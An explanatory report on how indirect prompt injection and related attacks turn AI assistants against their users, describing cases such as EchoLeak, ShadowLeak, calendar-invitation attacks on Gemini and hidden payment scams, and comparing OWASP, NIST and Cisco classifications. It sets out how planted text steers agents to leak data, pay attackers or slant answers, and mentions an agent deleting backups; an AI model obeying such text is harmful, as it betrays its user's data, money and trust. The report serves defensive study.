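# Security threats that generative AI systems pose to their users, and how planning and memory amplify them

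## Why can a generative AI system be turned against its own user?

A generative AI system combines a model that produces text, images or code with data sources, tools and an interface. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), trained to continue text and able to follow instructions in ordinary language. Early chatbots relied on their training and what the user typed. Current systems also search the web, open the user's mail and files, run code and make purchases. Much of their input therefore comes from strangers, some of whom intend to change what the system does. A web page or email can contain instructions that the system may carry out using the user's own access to accounts, files and money.

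### The parties, and whose harm is at issue

The user is the person or organisation the system works for. A developer builds the product and writes its standing instructions, and a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the underlying model. Sometimes one company does both. Anthropic calls the parties its Claude models are meant to help "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users.

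Third parties such as email senders, website owners and reviewers are not on that list, yet the model constantly reads what they write. Nearly all of these people are harmless. In its public explanation of prompt injection, OpenAI describes the attacker as a third party who misleads the model by slipping instructions into the conversation, and it compares the method to phishing.

Discussions of AI security often fail to distinguish between attacks that have different victims. Someone who gets a chatbot to help with a phishing campaign is misusing the model to harm the people who receive the emails. A rival firm that extracts a product's confidential instructions by questioning it harms the developer. A stranger who plants text on a web page to make someone else's assistant forward that person's mail harms the user. From here on, a "threat to the user" means an outsider's attack on the user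 through the user's own AI system.

Published classifications do not all separate attacks by the user from attacks on the user. *Generative AI Security* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks by whether the model is the target of an attack, a "fool" on which people rely too much, or a tool for criminals. Its "target" category covers both people who manipulate a chatbot for their own ends and outsiders who hijack someone else's. The "fool" category requires no determined attacker, since it includes models that write insecure code. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), separates the cases more usefully because it considers who the attacker is. It treats enabling misuse as a distinct aim, discusses the theft of prompts and model details separately, and observes that when a third party attacks through outside content, the primary user is often the one harmed.

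### One request, step by step

Suppose a travel assistant has access to the user's email, a browser, a payment tool and a file of stored notes. The user asks it to book a hotel near a conference in Lisbon, for the dates in the organiser's email, for at most 150 euros a night.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, describes how a request like this reaches the model. The application keeps a list of messages and gives each one a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. It converts the messages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes the sequence to the model. The model's context window is all the text and other input available to it when it produces its next output.

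A tool is a function the model can call, such as search, sending mail, running code or making a payment. To call one, the model produces a message addressed to that tool. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation under the role "tool", and invokes the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. An agent, such as the travel assistant, is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal.

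Its work on the Lisbon request might go like this:

1. The application fills the context window with the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the stored notes and the user's request. If the notes hold only what the user dictated, no stranger has written any of it.
2. The model calls the mail tool to look for the organiser's message. That message goes into the context window, along with anything else the search turns up. Outside text enters here, and anyone who knows the user's address can supply it.
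3. The model calls the browser and opens hotel sites, a booking site and some guest reviews. Outside text enters again, from hotels, advertisers and whoever left a review.
4. The model settles on a hotel and calls the payment tool. The merchant's reply comes back as a tool result, which is outside text too.
5. The model sends the user a summary and saves a note about the hotel. If the note repeats something from a web page, a stranger's words have moved into the stored notes, and the application may put them back into the context window months later.

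By the fourth step, strangers may have written most of the words in the context window, and the user has probably read few of them. The user also can't easily check every step, and people want such an assistant so that they don't have to. OpenAI gives booking a trip as an example of a task where explicitly confirming each step would often be impractical.

### Labels without force

The application attaches a role to each message, which records where the message came from. OpenAI's specification ranks these roles: system messages outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. Tool results and quoted text have "No Authority" by default, so in principle a model should follow instructions in them only if a higher-ranking instruction grants them authority.

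A role label travels in the same sequence of tokens as the text it describes, and the same layers of the network process both. As a result, models lack a hard architectural boundary between instructions and data (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, 2026). The label is just one clue to how the text should continue, and other clues can outweigh it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal states of several models and found that how a passage sounds has more influence than its label when the two conflict.

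Training can make a model follow the ranking more reliably. In *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), OpenAI described exercises in which a lower-ranking message is designed to make the model break a simple rule from a higher-ranking one, and a short program checks whether the model followed the rule. After this training, a small model's score on an internal test of conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. The trained model also resisted malicious instructions in tool results better. But a score of 0.95 on a fixed set of tests is a poor guarantee against an attacker who can choose the wording and try again. OpenAI also wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification, partly because no training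 process can cover every situation that arises in use.

Developers can also put markers around outside text or warn the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such measures useful engineering practice but says they "do not create a hard security boundary".

Forbidding the model to act on anything in a tool result would make the product much less useful. The organiser's email may tell delegates to book through a particular page and quote a discount code, and the user would be annoyed if the assistant ignored it. OpenAI's specification therefore lets a user delegate authority to outside text, but this can be dangerous. In one of its examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the instructions on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. Pasted text raises a similar problem, since a user who copies an article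 into a request puts a stranger's words in the user's own message. The position of a sentence in the context window therefore can't settle whether the assistant should act on it, because that depends on what the user wants.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, means placing instructions in a model's input to make the model depart from what its developer or user intended. NIST's glossary entry *prompt injection* defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party.

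In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the instructions into the system. For example, a customer might try to talk a shop's chatbot into selling a car for one dollar, and the shop would bear the loss if he succeeded. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in content that the system retrieves, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is usually the user.

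Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. They noted that researchers had previously assumed that whoever prompted the model was its user. They described several routes by which an attacker can deliver the text, such as leaving it on a public page for a search to retrieve, emailing it to someone whose assistant processes the inbox, or tricking people into copying and pasting it into a chatbot. The Lisbon request is open to the first two routes at steps 2 and 3.

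The indirect form is attractive to attackers because it can reach many users. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, point out that a single poisoned page or document can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. An attacker who alters a popular page about Lisbon hotels, for example, does no extra work for each additional victim.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. Many writers use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, and even NIST is inconsistent, defining a jailbreak as a kind of direct attack but also listing jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect attacks. Brodt and colleagues treat the two as separate stages of promptware, their term for prompts engineered to work as malware inside an LLM application. Prompt injection gets the attacker's instructions into the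 context window, and jailbreaking then overcomes the model's refusal to act on them, if it would refuse.

Forwarding an email and paying a hotel are ordinary jobs for a travel assistant, and no one has trained the model to decline them. An attacker who wants the assistant to forward the wrong email or pay the wrong account may therefore need no jailbreak. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects the public from misuse, but it does much less to protect the user of an agent.

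### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

NIST compares the flaw behind many LLM attacks to the one that allows SQL injection, an older kind of attack, because in both cases data and instructions arrive through the same channel. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a booking site copies the text from its "city" box straight into an SQL query, a visitor can enter database commands instead of a city and get the database to run them.

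Databases have a dependable remedy, the parameterised query. The developer writes the query in advance with an empty slot, and the program passes the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot. The database engine then treats whatever the visitor typed as the name of a city, never as a command.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests they can be fixed the same way. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a developer can enforce the separation. Inside an LLM, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve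 him. The model processes both the recruiter's request and the hidden line as text from which to predict what comes next. Existing defences try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one, and he thinks it very possible that none will ever prevent prompt injection as well as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

Zhu and colleagues gave a further reason in 2024: a parameterised query requires the developer to specify which part is code and which is data, and LLM inputs do not always divide that way. People often show a model a few worked examples and leave it to infer the task, so the examples serve as both data and instruction. Parameterised queries also restrict a program to templates prepared in advance, so a travel assistant that relied on them would be as limited as a booking form.

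Separating instructions from data may still be possible. The 2026 survey of LLM vulnerabilities lists several lines of research towards this, including marked regions of the context window whose contents cannot act as instructions, and policy software outside the model that decides which content may authorise an action. According to the survey, the hard part is making such labels effective "rather than merely decorative".

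Brodt and colleagues instead object that the SQL comparison understates the damage. The table below is based on their comparison of the two attacks, except for the last row, which comes from David C's argument.

| | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | No separation between SQL code and data | No separation between instructions and input |
| Form of the attack | SQL text | Ordinary language, images or audio |
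| What executes it | The database engine | The LLM |
| Same result every time? | Yes | No |
| Reach of the damage | The database | The whole application and its permissions |
| Remedy at the root | Parameterised queries | None so far |

Two of these rows matter especially to users. Because results vary, an attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt, so a single clean test is little evidence that a product is safe. Researchers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's stated aim. How far the damage reaches depends on what the developer has connected to the system. Brodt and colleagues consider script injection a closer comparison, since hostile code runs inside an application and can misuse whatever the application can do.

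David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a privileged program that someone without those privileges manages to use for his own purposes. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that a successful injection could do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. In the travel assistant's case, someone who writes a hotel review could use the user's mailbox and payment tool, because the assistant reads the review and has access to both tools during the same booking.

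## What can an attacker do to a user through hidden instructions?

When Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023, they adapted older classifications of cyber threats to systems built on LLMs and listed six threats: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. The list covers most of what researchers have found since. But the evidence for it was thin in 2023, and better evidence for several of the threats appeared only in 2025 and 2026.

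### The six threats and how the researchers tested them

One can classify an attack by its technique, such as white text on a white page, or by its threat, meaning what the attacker gets out of it. Greshake and colleagues chose threats because they expected both techniques and models to keep improving and wanted a scheme that would still apply. A case from July 2026 shows the advantage. The journalist Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* the firm Manifold Security's finding that any other extension in the user's browser could forge a mouse click and make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This attack needs no hidden text, so a list of injection techniques would not cover it, but it still fits the threat category of information gathering.

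Security engineers usually sort losses into three kinds. A user loses confidentiality when an outsider reads private data, integrity when the system's answers or actions no longer follow the user's wishes, and availability when the system stops doing its job. The table applies these three kinds, with financial loss as a fourth, to the six threats.

| Threat | What the attacker does through the model | Main loss to the user | Tested in 2023 on |
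|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Draws out private data and sends it away | Confidentiality | Bing Chat, synthetic application |
| Fraud | Gets someone to hand over money or passwords | Money, confidentiality | Bing Chat |
| Intrusion | Takes control of the system or keeps a foothold in it | Integrity, and then whatever the system can reach | Synthetic application, GitHub Copilot |
| Malware | Spreads harmful links, or instructions that copy themselves | Integrity | Bing Chat, synthetic application |
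| Manipulated content | Falsifies or slants summaries and search answers | Integrity | Bing Chat |
| Availability | Slows, blocks or cripples the system | Availability | Bing Chat |

The synthetic application was a chat program that the researchers built on OpenAI's models. Its tools for searching, opening web pages, handling email, looking up contacts and storing notes were all mock-ups that returned prepared content. The researchers also tested a real product, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat. They put hidden instructions into web files on their own computers and opened the files in Microsoft's Edge browser, where a sidebar let Bing Chat read the current page. They worked locally so that nobody else's chatbot would pick up the instructions. As a result, none of their tests covered the whole route from a public page through a search engine to another person's chatbot.

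They reported no success rates either. The outcome of a long conversation depends on the user's questions and replies, which makes it hard to score, and they left that work to others. They offered transcripts and descriptions, and remarked that their prompts had often worked on the first attempt. This is good evidence that attacks on the systems of 2023 were easy to write, but it doesn't show how often they would have succeeded against ordinary users, let alone how they would fare against current models. Perhaps the most telling result was that Bing Chat's filter ended the session when a user typed in a known jailbreak, but didn't stop the chatbot from following such instructions when they came from a web page.

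### How the instructions arrive

Greshake and colleagues grouped the ways of delivering hidden instructions into four methods. Planting the instructions in a hotel review that a travel assistant later retrieves is passive delivery, while emailing them to the victim is active delivery. An attacker using passive delivery can also push their own page up the search rankings or put the instructions in a software package's documentation.

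In user-driven delivery, the user enters the attacker's text into the assistant. The 2023 examples were a website that adds words to whatever a visitor copies from it, and a post that dares people to try a prompt in a language they can't read. Microsoft (2026) described a more convenient method, in which businesses put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the text arrives as the user's own message, the assistant has more reason to obey it than to obey text on a web page.

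The fourth method, hidden injection, makes the text harder to notice. The researchers concealed a short instruction in a mock Wikipedia page about Albert Einstein, which got their synthetic application to fetch a longer instruction from elsewhere. They also got Bing Chat to follow encoded instructions. An attacker can combine hiding with the other three methods by concealing text in a web page, an email or a button.

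An attacker can use any of these methods in a targeted or an untargeted attack. An untargeted attacker, like an ordinary phisher, wants as many victims as possible and doesn't care who they are. A targeted attacker picks the recipient of a particular email, or people who search for a particular subject. Greshake and colleagues imagined a government planting instructions on pages that journalists covering a sensitive topic would probably visit. Targeting normally takes effort, but Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, point out that an attack by calendar invitation needs little more than the victim's address, and that an attacker can add victims just by sending more invitations.

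### Data theft

In the 2023 demonstration of information gathering, the attacker aimed to learn the user's real name. One of the researchers played the user and asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked friendly questions about his plans and his work. When he mentioned that he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his own name. It then offered him a link to an "exclusive" community with his name encoded in the address, so that a click would have sent the name to the attacker. The injected text instructed the chatbot to be persuasive but did not specify how. However, the researcher was playing along, and the team conceded that some of the chatbot's attempts were blatant.

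They predicted that theft would become easier once assistants could read mail, because the attacker would no longer need to talk the user into anything. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft was building into its office programs, and so could not test the prediction there. Two years later the security firm Aim Security did. Its attack, EchoLeak, worked as follows, according to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*:

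1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant text, and the attacker's email turns up among the results.
3. The instructions in the email cause Copilot to pick out sensitive information and write it into the web address of an image in its answer.
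4. The employee's program tries to load the image. In doing so it passes the address, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, and at most sees a broken image. The attack got past a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and a restriction on the sites from which the program could load images. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. An email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, but nothing left the company until the user clicked the link.

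EchoLeak is not strictly "zero-click", since the employee must still ask Copilot something, but this requirement hardly protects people who use an assistant every day. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that some injections may work without any user input.

Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed its servers in May, and the two companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5 (high). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the public record, which classifies the flaw by its technique, command injection, and lists information disclosure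 as its effect.

EchoLeak showed that a single email could defeat several layers of protection in a widely used office product. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which a prompt injection was "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but that is too strong. No criminal is known to have used it, and researchers had already taken data from real products in much the same way. Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, counts about a dozen such products and sees no new pattern in EchoLeak.

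A similar attack on ChatGPT, ShadowLeak, appeared within months. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an email with invisible instructions that got ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, connected to the user's Gmail, to look for sensitive data and visit a web address containing it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own network might not have seen it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025, and here too there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

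### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together leave a system open to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the content that make the agent gather the data and send it to the attacker.

The travel assistant has all three capabilities before it looks at any hotels. At step 2 of the Lisbon request, it searches the user's mailbox, which provides two of them because it holds both private correspondence and messages from strangers. The third is the assistant's ability to send mail.

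Removing the assistant's ability to send email would not be enough to protect the user's data. The assistant also has a browser, and opening a web address sends that address to the site's owner, including any data written into it. The EchoLeak attack worked even though Copilot could not send email by itself. Even an assistant without a browser could put a link in its summary for the user to click. For this reason, Willison considers the possible ways to leak data almost limitless.

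The assistant also needs untrusted content, because it has to read what hotels and guests have written to compare hotels. Access to private data is easier to give up here. The user could type in the conference dates and keep the mailbox disconnected, though this would be less convenient. An attacker would then have less to steal, but the payment tool and the stored notes may still hold something valuable.

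Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have reported this kind of flaw since April 2023. The vendor usually responds by blocking the route by which data could leave. Willison worries more about people who assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, and no supplier can make the whole combination safe. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had all three capabilities by itself. It could read public reports that anyone can file, open the user's private code, and publish proposed changes that could contain that code.

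The trifecta is a condition only for data theft. Hidden instructions can still make an agent without private data pay the wrong person, or make one without an outside connection give its user bad advice. Even when an agent has all three capabilities, how often an attempt at data theft would succeed depends on the model and the safeguards around it.

### Fraud and malware

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated fraud by having Bing Chat tell the user that he had won an Amazon gift card and must verify his account to claim it. The chatbot added, without being told to, that the offer would soon expire. The user could lose a password or money, as in a phishing email, but the message comes from a search assistant he has reason to trust. The researchers thought that people who had learned to distrust emails might not yet distrust a chatbot.

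The malware demonstration worked almost the same way, but the link led to a different page. Bing Chat was told only to get the user to follow a link, and it presented the link as an urgent security update for his browser. In a subtler version, the chatbot placed the link among its ordinary suggestions for further reading. On the synthetic application, the researchers also showed that an injected email could make the assistant forward that same email to the user's contacts.

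In these cases the model deceives a person, who can still refuse, but an agent with a payment tool can itself be tricked into paying on the user's behalf. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a live website that poses as documentation for programming software. Text hidden from human visitors tells AI agents that they must buy a three-dollar licence to clear an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, with no spending limit and no real money, and tested it with 26 models, four of which paid. The criminals' cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the licence price, so they don't prove that any real agent fell for the scam.

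A user who limits the travel assistant to 150 euros a night has given it no instructions about a three-euro "booking key", and may never notice such a small charge on a bank statement.

Hidden instructions can tell an AI assistant to run destructive code, but so far there is only evidence of attempts. Google searched an archive of the public web for injected instructions and found several sites with commands that would delete every file on a user's computer if their AI assistant carried them out. Google thought the commands were unlikely to work and that most of the people behind them were pranksters or experimenters. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, also found destructive commands on live pages.

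### Intrusion

Intrusion means gaining control of the system, which an attacker may want more than any particular information it holds. Greshake and colleagues got their synthetic application to fetch new instructions from a mock attacker's server before answering each request. The only visible effect was that the application began to talk like a pirate, but the attacker could have changed the instructions at any time. In another test, the application saved part of the injected text in its notes and was compromised again when it read them in a later session.

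Their weakest attack was on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They put instructions in a comment inside a software package. When a programmer opened the package, the comment could enter the model's context window and affect its suggestions. The attack worked in small examples but depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much less effective in larger projects. The researchers could not be sure why, because GitHub kept secret how Copilot chose the code it read. Someone who installs a hostile package has already let the attacker run code on their own machine, so the added danger is that automated tests do not catch a comment.

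An attacker can do very little through some systems. A researcher at the security firm Forcepoint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, considers a browser assistant that can only summarise pages "low-risk". Google's Gemini assistants, which Nassi and colleagues attacked in early 2025, let an attacker do much more. Nassi's team usually put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the conversation along with the real appointments.

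From there they got Gemini to delete a calendar event, switch on a boiler and open the windows of an apartment. On an Android phone they could make it start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. Google had tried to stop an attack on one service from spreading to others by giving the calendar, the home controls and other services separate agents that could not start one another. But each agent reported its results to a coordinating model that could start any of them, so an instruction in the calendar could still lead to the home controls being used.

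The researchers attacked only their own accounts and told Google in February 2025. Google responded by asking for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and improving its detection of injected text. Its statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. They showed that the attacks were possible on the product at the time, but not that anyone had used them on an unwilling victim.

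### Manipulated content

Besides giving the model an extra, malicious task, an attacker can corrupt the task the user asked for. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly, deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, favour one side in politics and insert advertising. In another test, they had it withhold any information that came from *The New York Times*. When pressed for a reason, the chatbot said the newspaper had lost its credibility and cited an irrelevant article reporting that Twitter had removed the newspaper's verification badge.

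In this case, the user gets an answer, but an attacker has interfered with it, which compromises its integrity. The user may also find the answer hard to check. The researchers thought the risk was greatest when checking takes a lot of work, as with long documents or sources in a foreign language.

Commercial manipulation is now easy to find. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation in the assistant's memory. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminal gangs, and they included health and financial services companies and one that sold security products. Google found similar self-promotion in the text of ordinary web pages. These are counts of attempts, however. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it did not measure how many users got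 a different answer as a result.

Manipulation can also reach people who don't use AI. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military" glasses whose page contained hidden text instructing AI systems to approve it. The text was meant to deceive the automated reviewer that screens advertisements, and the eventual victims would be the people who saw the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a reviewer in actual use.

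### Availability

An attacker may simply want the system to fail. Greshake and colleagues gave Bing Chat long tasks to carry out before each answer, and it often ran out of time without answering. They also exploited a quirk in how it handled a special marker, which often made it return links with no text. They could often stop it from searching, too.

In one test, injected text made Bing Chat garble its search queries with characters that looked correct on screen. The searches returned irrelevant pages, and Bing Chat sometimes invented an answer and cited those pages in support. Because the chatbot still appeared to work, a user might not notice the failure.

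Hidden instructions can harm a user even when the person who wrote them was not targeting users. Google found a web page that lures AI systems to another page, which sends an endless stream of text and never finishes loading. The site's owner presumably wants to keep AI systems away. But if the travel assistant followed that link on the last evening of a discount, the user would still miss the discount.

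### Where the categories overlap, and what they miss

The six threats overlap, because intrusion and much of malware describe how an attack works, while theft and fraud describe its purpose. EchoLeak is a case of information gathering, but it works by taking control of what Copilot does, which is intrusion. The Microsoft buttons also count as intrusion because they plant something lasting in the system, but they do so to manipulate later answers. Greshake and colleagues classified the garbled searches that ended in invented answers as an availability threat, because the falsehoods were a by-product of the attack and not its purpose. An observer who saw only a false answer could not tell whether the falsehood was the attack's purpose or a by-product.

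Overlap between categories does little harm as long as one describes both the means and the end. The categories have a more serious weakness with answers that are only slightly skewed. Suppose a hotel's website gets the travel assistant to prefer that hotel. The user asked for a room near the conference for at most 150 euros and receives one for 148, when the assistant would otherwise have found a quieter one for 120. His data are safe, his payment went to a real hotel, and every sentence in the summary is true. "Manipulated content" is the nearest category, and the advertising test of 2023 is a similar case. But the category includes no measure of what the user lost, which is the advice he would have received without the interference.

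The severity of such attacks is hard to rate. Nassi and colleagues count disinformation as a minor harm with negligible financial impact, because their scale considers its effect on the user's state of mind. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of a finance director whose assistant recommends a supplier it has been instructed to favour, and whose company then commits millions to the contract. The cost of a slanted answer depends on the decision that someone bases on it. It may be 28 euros for a single hotel night, but the hotel could gain a good deal if everyone who asks about hotels in Lisbon gets the same slanted answer.

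The line between attack and marketing is also unclear. Google found website owners who had added instructions so that AI summaries would include useful context, and it considered them harmless. A hotel that asks assistants to mention its free airport bus is doing much the same as one that asks them to rank it first. The difference is whether users would object if they knew, and they usually don't know. To find out, they would have to put the same question to an assistant that had never read the page. Even a different recommendation would not prove tampering, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

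## What other threats do later classifications list?

The six threats of 2023 all begin with text that an attacker planted for a model to read. Later classifications also cover attacks that reach the user through the model's training data, an add-on the user installed, or a software package whose name the model made up. These classifications are hard to compare because each sorts something different: software weaknesses, agent risks, properties of attacks, or the stages of a single attack.

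### Four ways to sort the same attack

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, is best known for its list of the ten most critical risks in web applications. It now keeps two similar lists for AI, both of which apply to the travel assistant. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, updated in August 2026, ranks the risks of software that contains a model. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, covers systems that use tools, keep memories and take actions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the update, distinguishes the lists by whether the model is a component or an actor.

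NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by five properties: the type of AI system, the stage in the model's life at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. An attacker may aim to breach availability, integrity or privacy (in effect, confidentiality), or to enable misuse by getting round the system's restrictions. Attackers may have access to the training data, the model itself, or resources such as web pages that the model will read. Some can only send the model queries.

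Brodt and colleagues instead divide an attack into seven successive stages, from when hostile text enters the context window to the final theft or damage.

Suppose a hotel review makes the travel assistant forward the user's mail to a stranger. On OWASP's LLM list, this is prompt injection leading to sensitive information disclosure, and probably also excessive agency, since the assistant could send the mail without asking. On the agentic list, it is goal hijacking and tool misuse. In NIST's scheme, it is a privacy attack on a deployed system by someone who controls a resource. In the promptware scheme, it is two stages, initial access and an action on the attacker's objective. These descriptions are compatible, but because one incident can be three risks in one scheme and two stages in another, counts from different schemes can't be compared.

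The table matches each threat of 2023 with its nearest equivalents. It leaves out prompt injection and initial access, which apply to every row.

| Threat in 2023 | OWASP's LLM list (2026) | OWASP's agentic list (2025) | Goal in Vassilev and colleagues | Stage in Brodt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Sensitive information disclosure | Agent goal hijack | Privacy | Actions on objective |
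| Fraud | Excessive agency, if the agent itself pays | Tool misuse; human-agent trust exploitation | Integrity | Actions on objective |
| Intrusion | Excessive agency | Agent goal hijack; memory and context poisoning | Integrity | Persistence; command and control |
| Malware | Improper output handling, in part | Unexpected code execution | Integrity | Lateral movement; actions on objective |
| Manipulated content | Misinformation | Human-agent trust exploitation | Integrity | Actions on objective |
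| Availability | Unbounded consumption | No close match | Availability | Actions on objective |

Four of the six threats fall under "integrity" in NIST's scheme, so that label alone doesn't distinguish a slanted hotel recommendation from a stolen payment. The older list is better for describing what happened to the user.

However, it does not cover several threats on the newer lists. It leaves out supply-chain attacks and poisoned training data, because the attacker acts before the user's system reads anything. It also leaves out the agentic list's entries on identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures, in which one agent's error sets off others. In 2023, few people were running groups of agents with their own credentials.

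Other additions fall outside the 2023 list because they are not attacks on the user. Misuse, one of NIST's four goals, harms the public. "Hidden context exposure" on the LLM list concerns the developer's confidential instructions and tool descriptions. "Rogue agents" can cause their owner a serious loss without any attacker. *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (Berenstein, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to cut storage costs and does so by deleting the backups.

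The evidence behind the agentic list is uneven. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to it, and its reviewers included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Announcing the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say that the risks "are not theoretical", but they name incidents for only six of the ten, such as EchoLeak for goal hijacking and an attack on Gemini's memory for memory poisoning. They name none for insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust.

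Cisco, the network equipment company, has tried to combine all of this in one scheme. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) list 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content. They also graded the existing schemes on seven points, including supply chains, systems with several agents, and inputs other than text. NIST and OWASP got only partial marks on supply chains and agents, and OWASP got none for images and sound. Only Cisco's own framework got full marks on every point. The grades are best read as Cisco's case for a new framework. OWASP's grade for images and sound is also out of date, since its 2026 entry on prompt injection covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video.

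### What moved in OWASP's 2026 ranking

The ranks below come from Invicti's guide.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that makes the model depart from what the developer intended |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching someone who should not have it |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or independence than the task needs |
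| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data or software from third parties |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training or later adjustment of the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use of computing, which can drain a budget or block a service |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong or misleading output on which a person or program acts |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of developer instructions, tool descriptions and similar material |
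| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer that finds documents or memories for the model |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks |

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Its three main causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. An assistant that only needs to read the conference email but can also delete messages has a function it doesn't need. If it can open every mailbox in the company, it has too many permissions, and if it can pay without asking, it may have too much autonomy. With any of the three, a small error or a successful injection causes a larger loss.

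The rise largely reflects a change in how companies use models. An engineer at Keeper Security told the security company ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and file access were normal. Unbounded consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth by Invicti's figures, although Invicti calls the other rise the biggest on the list. A single request to an agent can now set off dozens of model calls and searches, so an attacker can run up a large bill at little cost.

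Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high ranking of excessive agency. He argues that an AI system needs freedom to act so it can find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it would make it less secure. His argument may be reasonable for an agent that maintains software, but it has little bearing on a travel assistant, which gains no security from being able to delete its user's mail.

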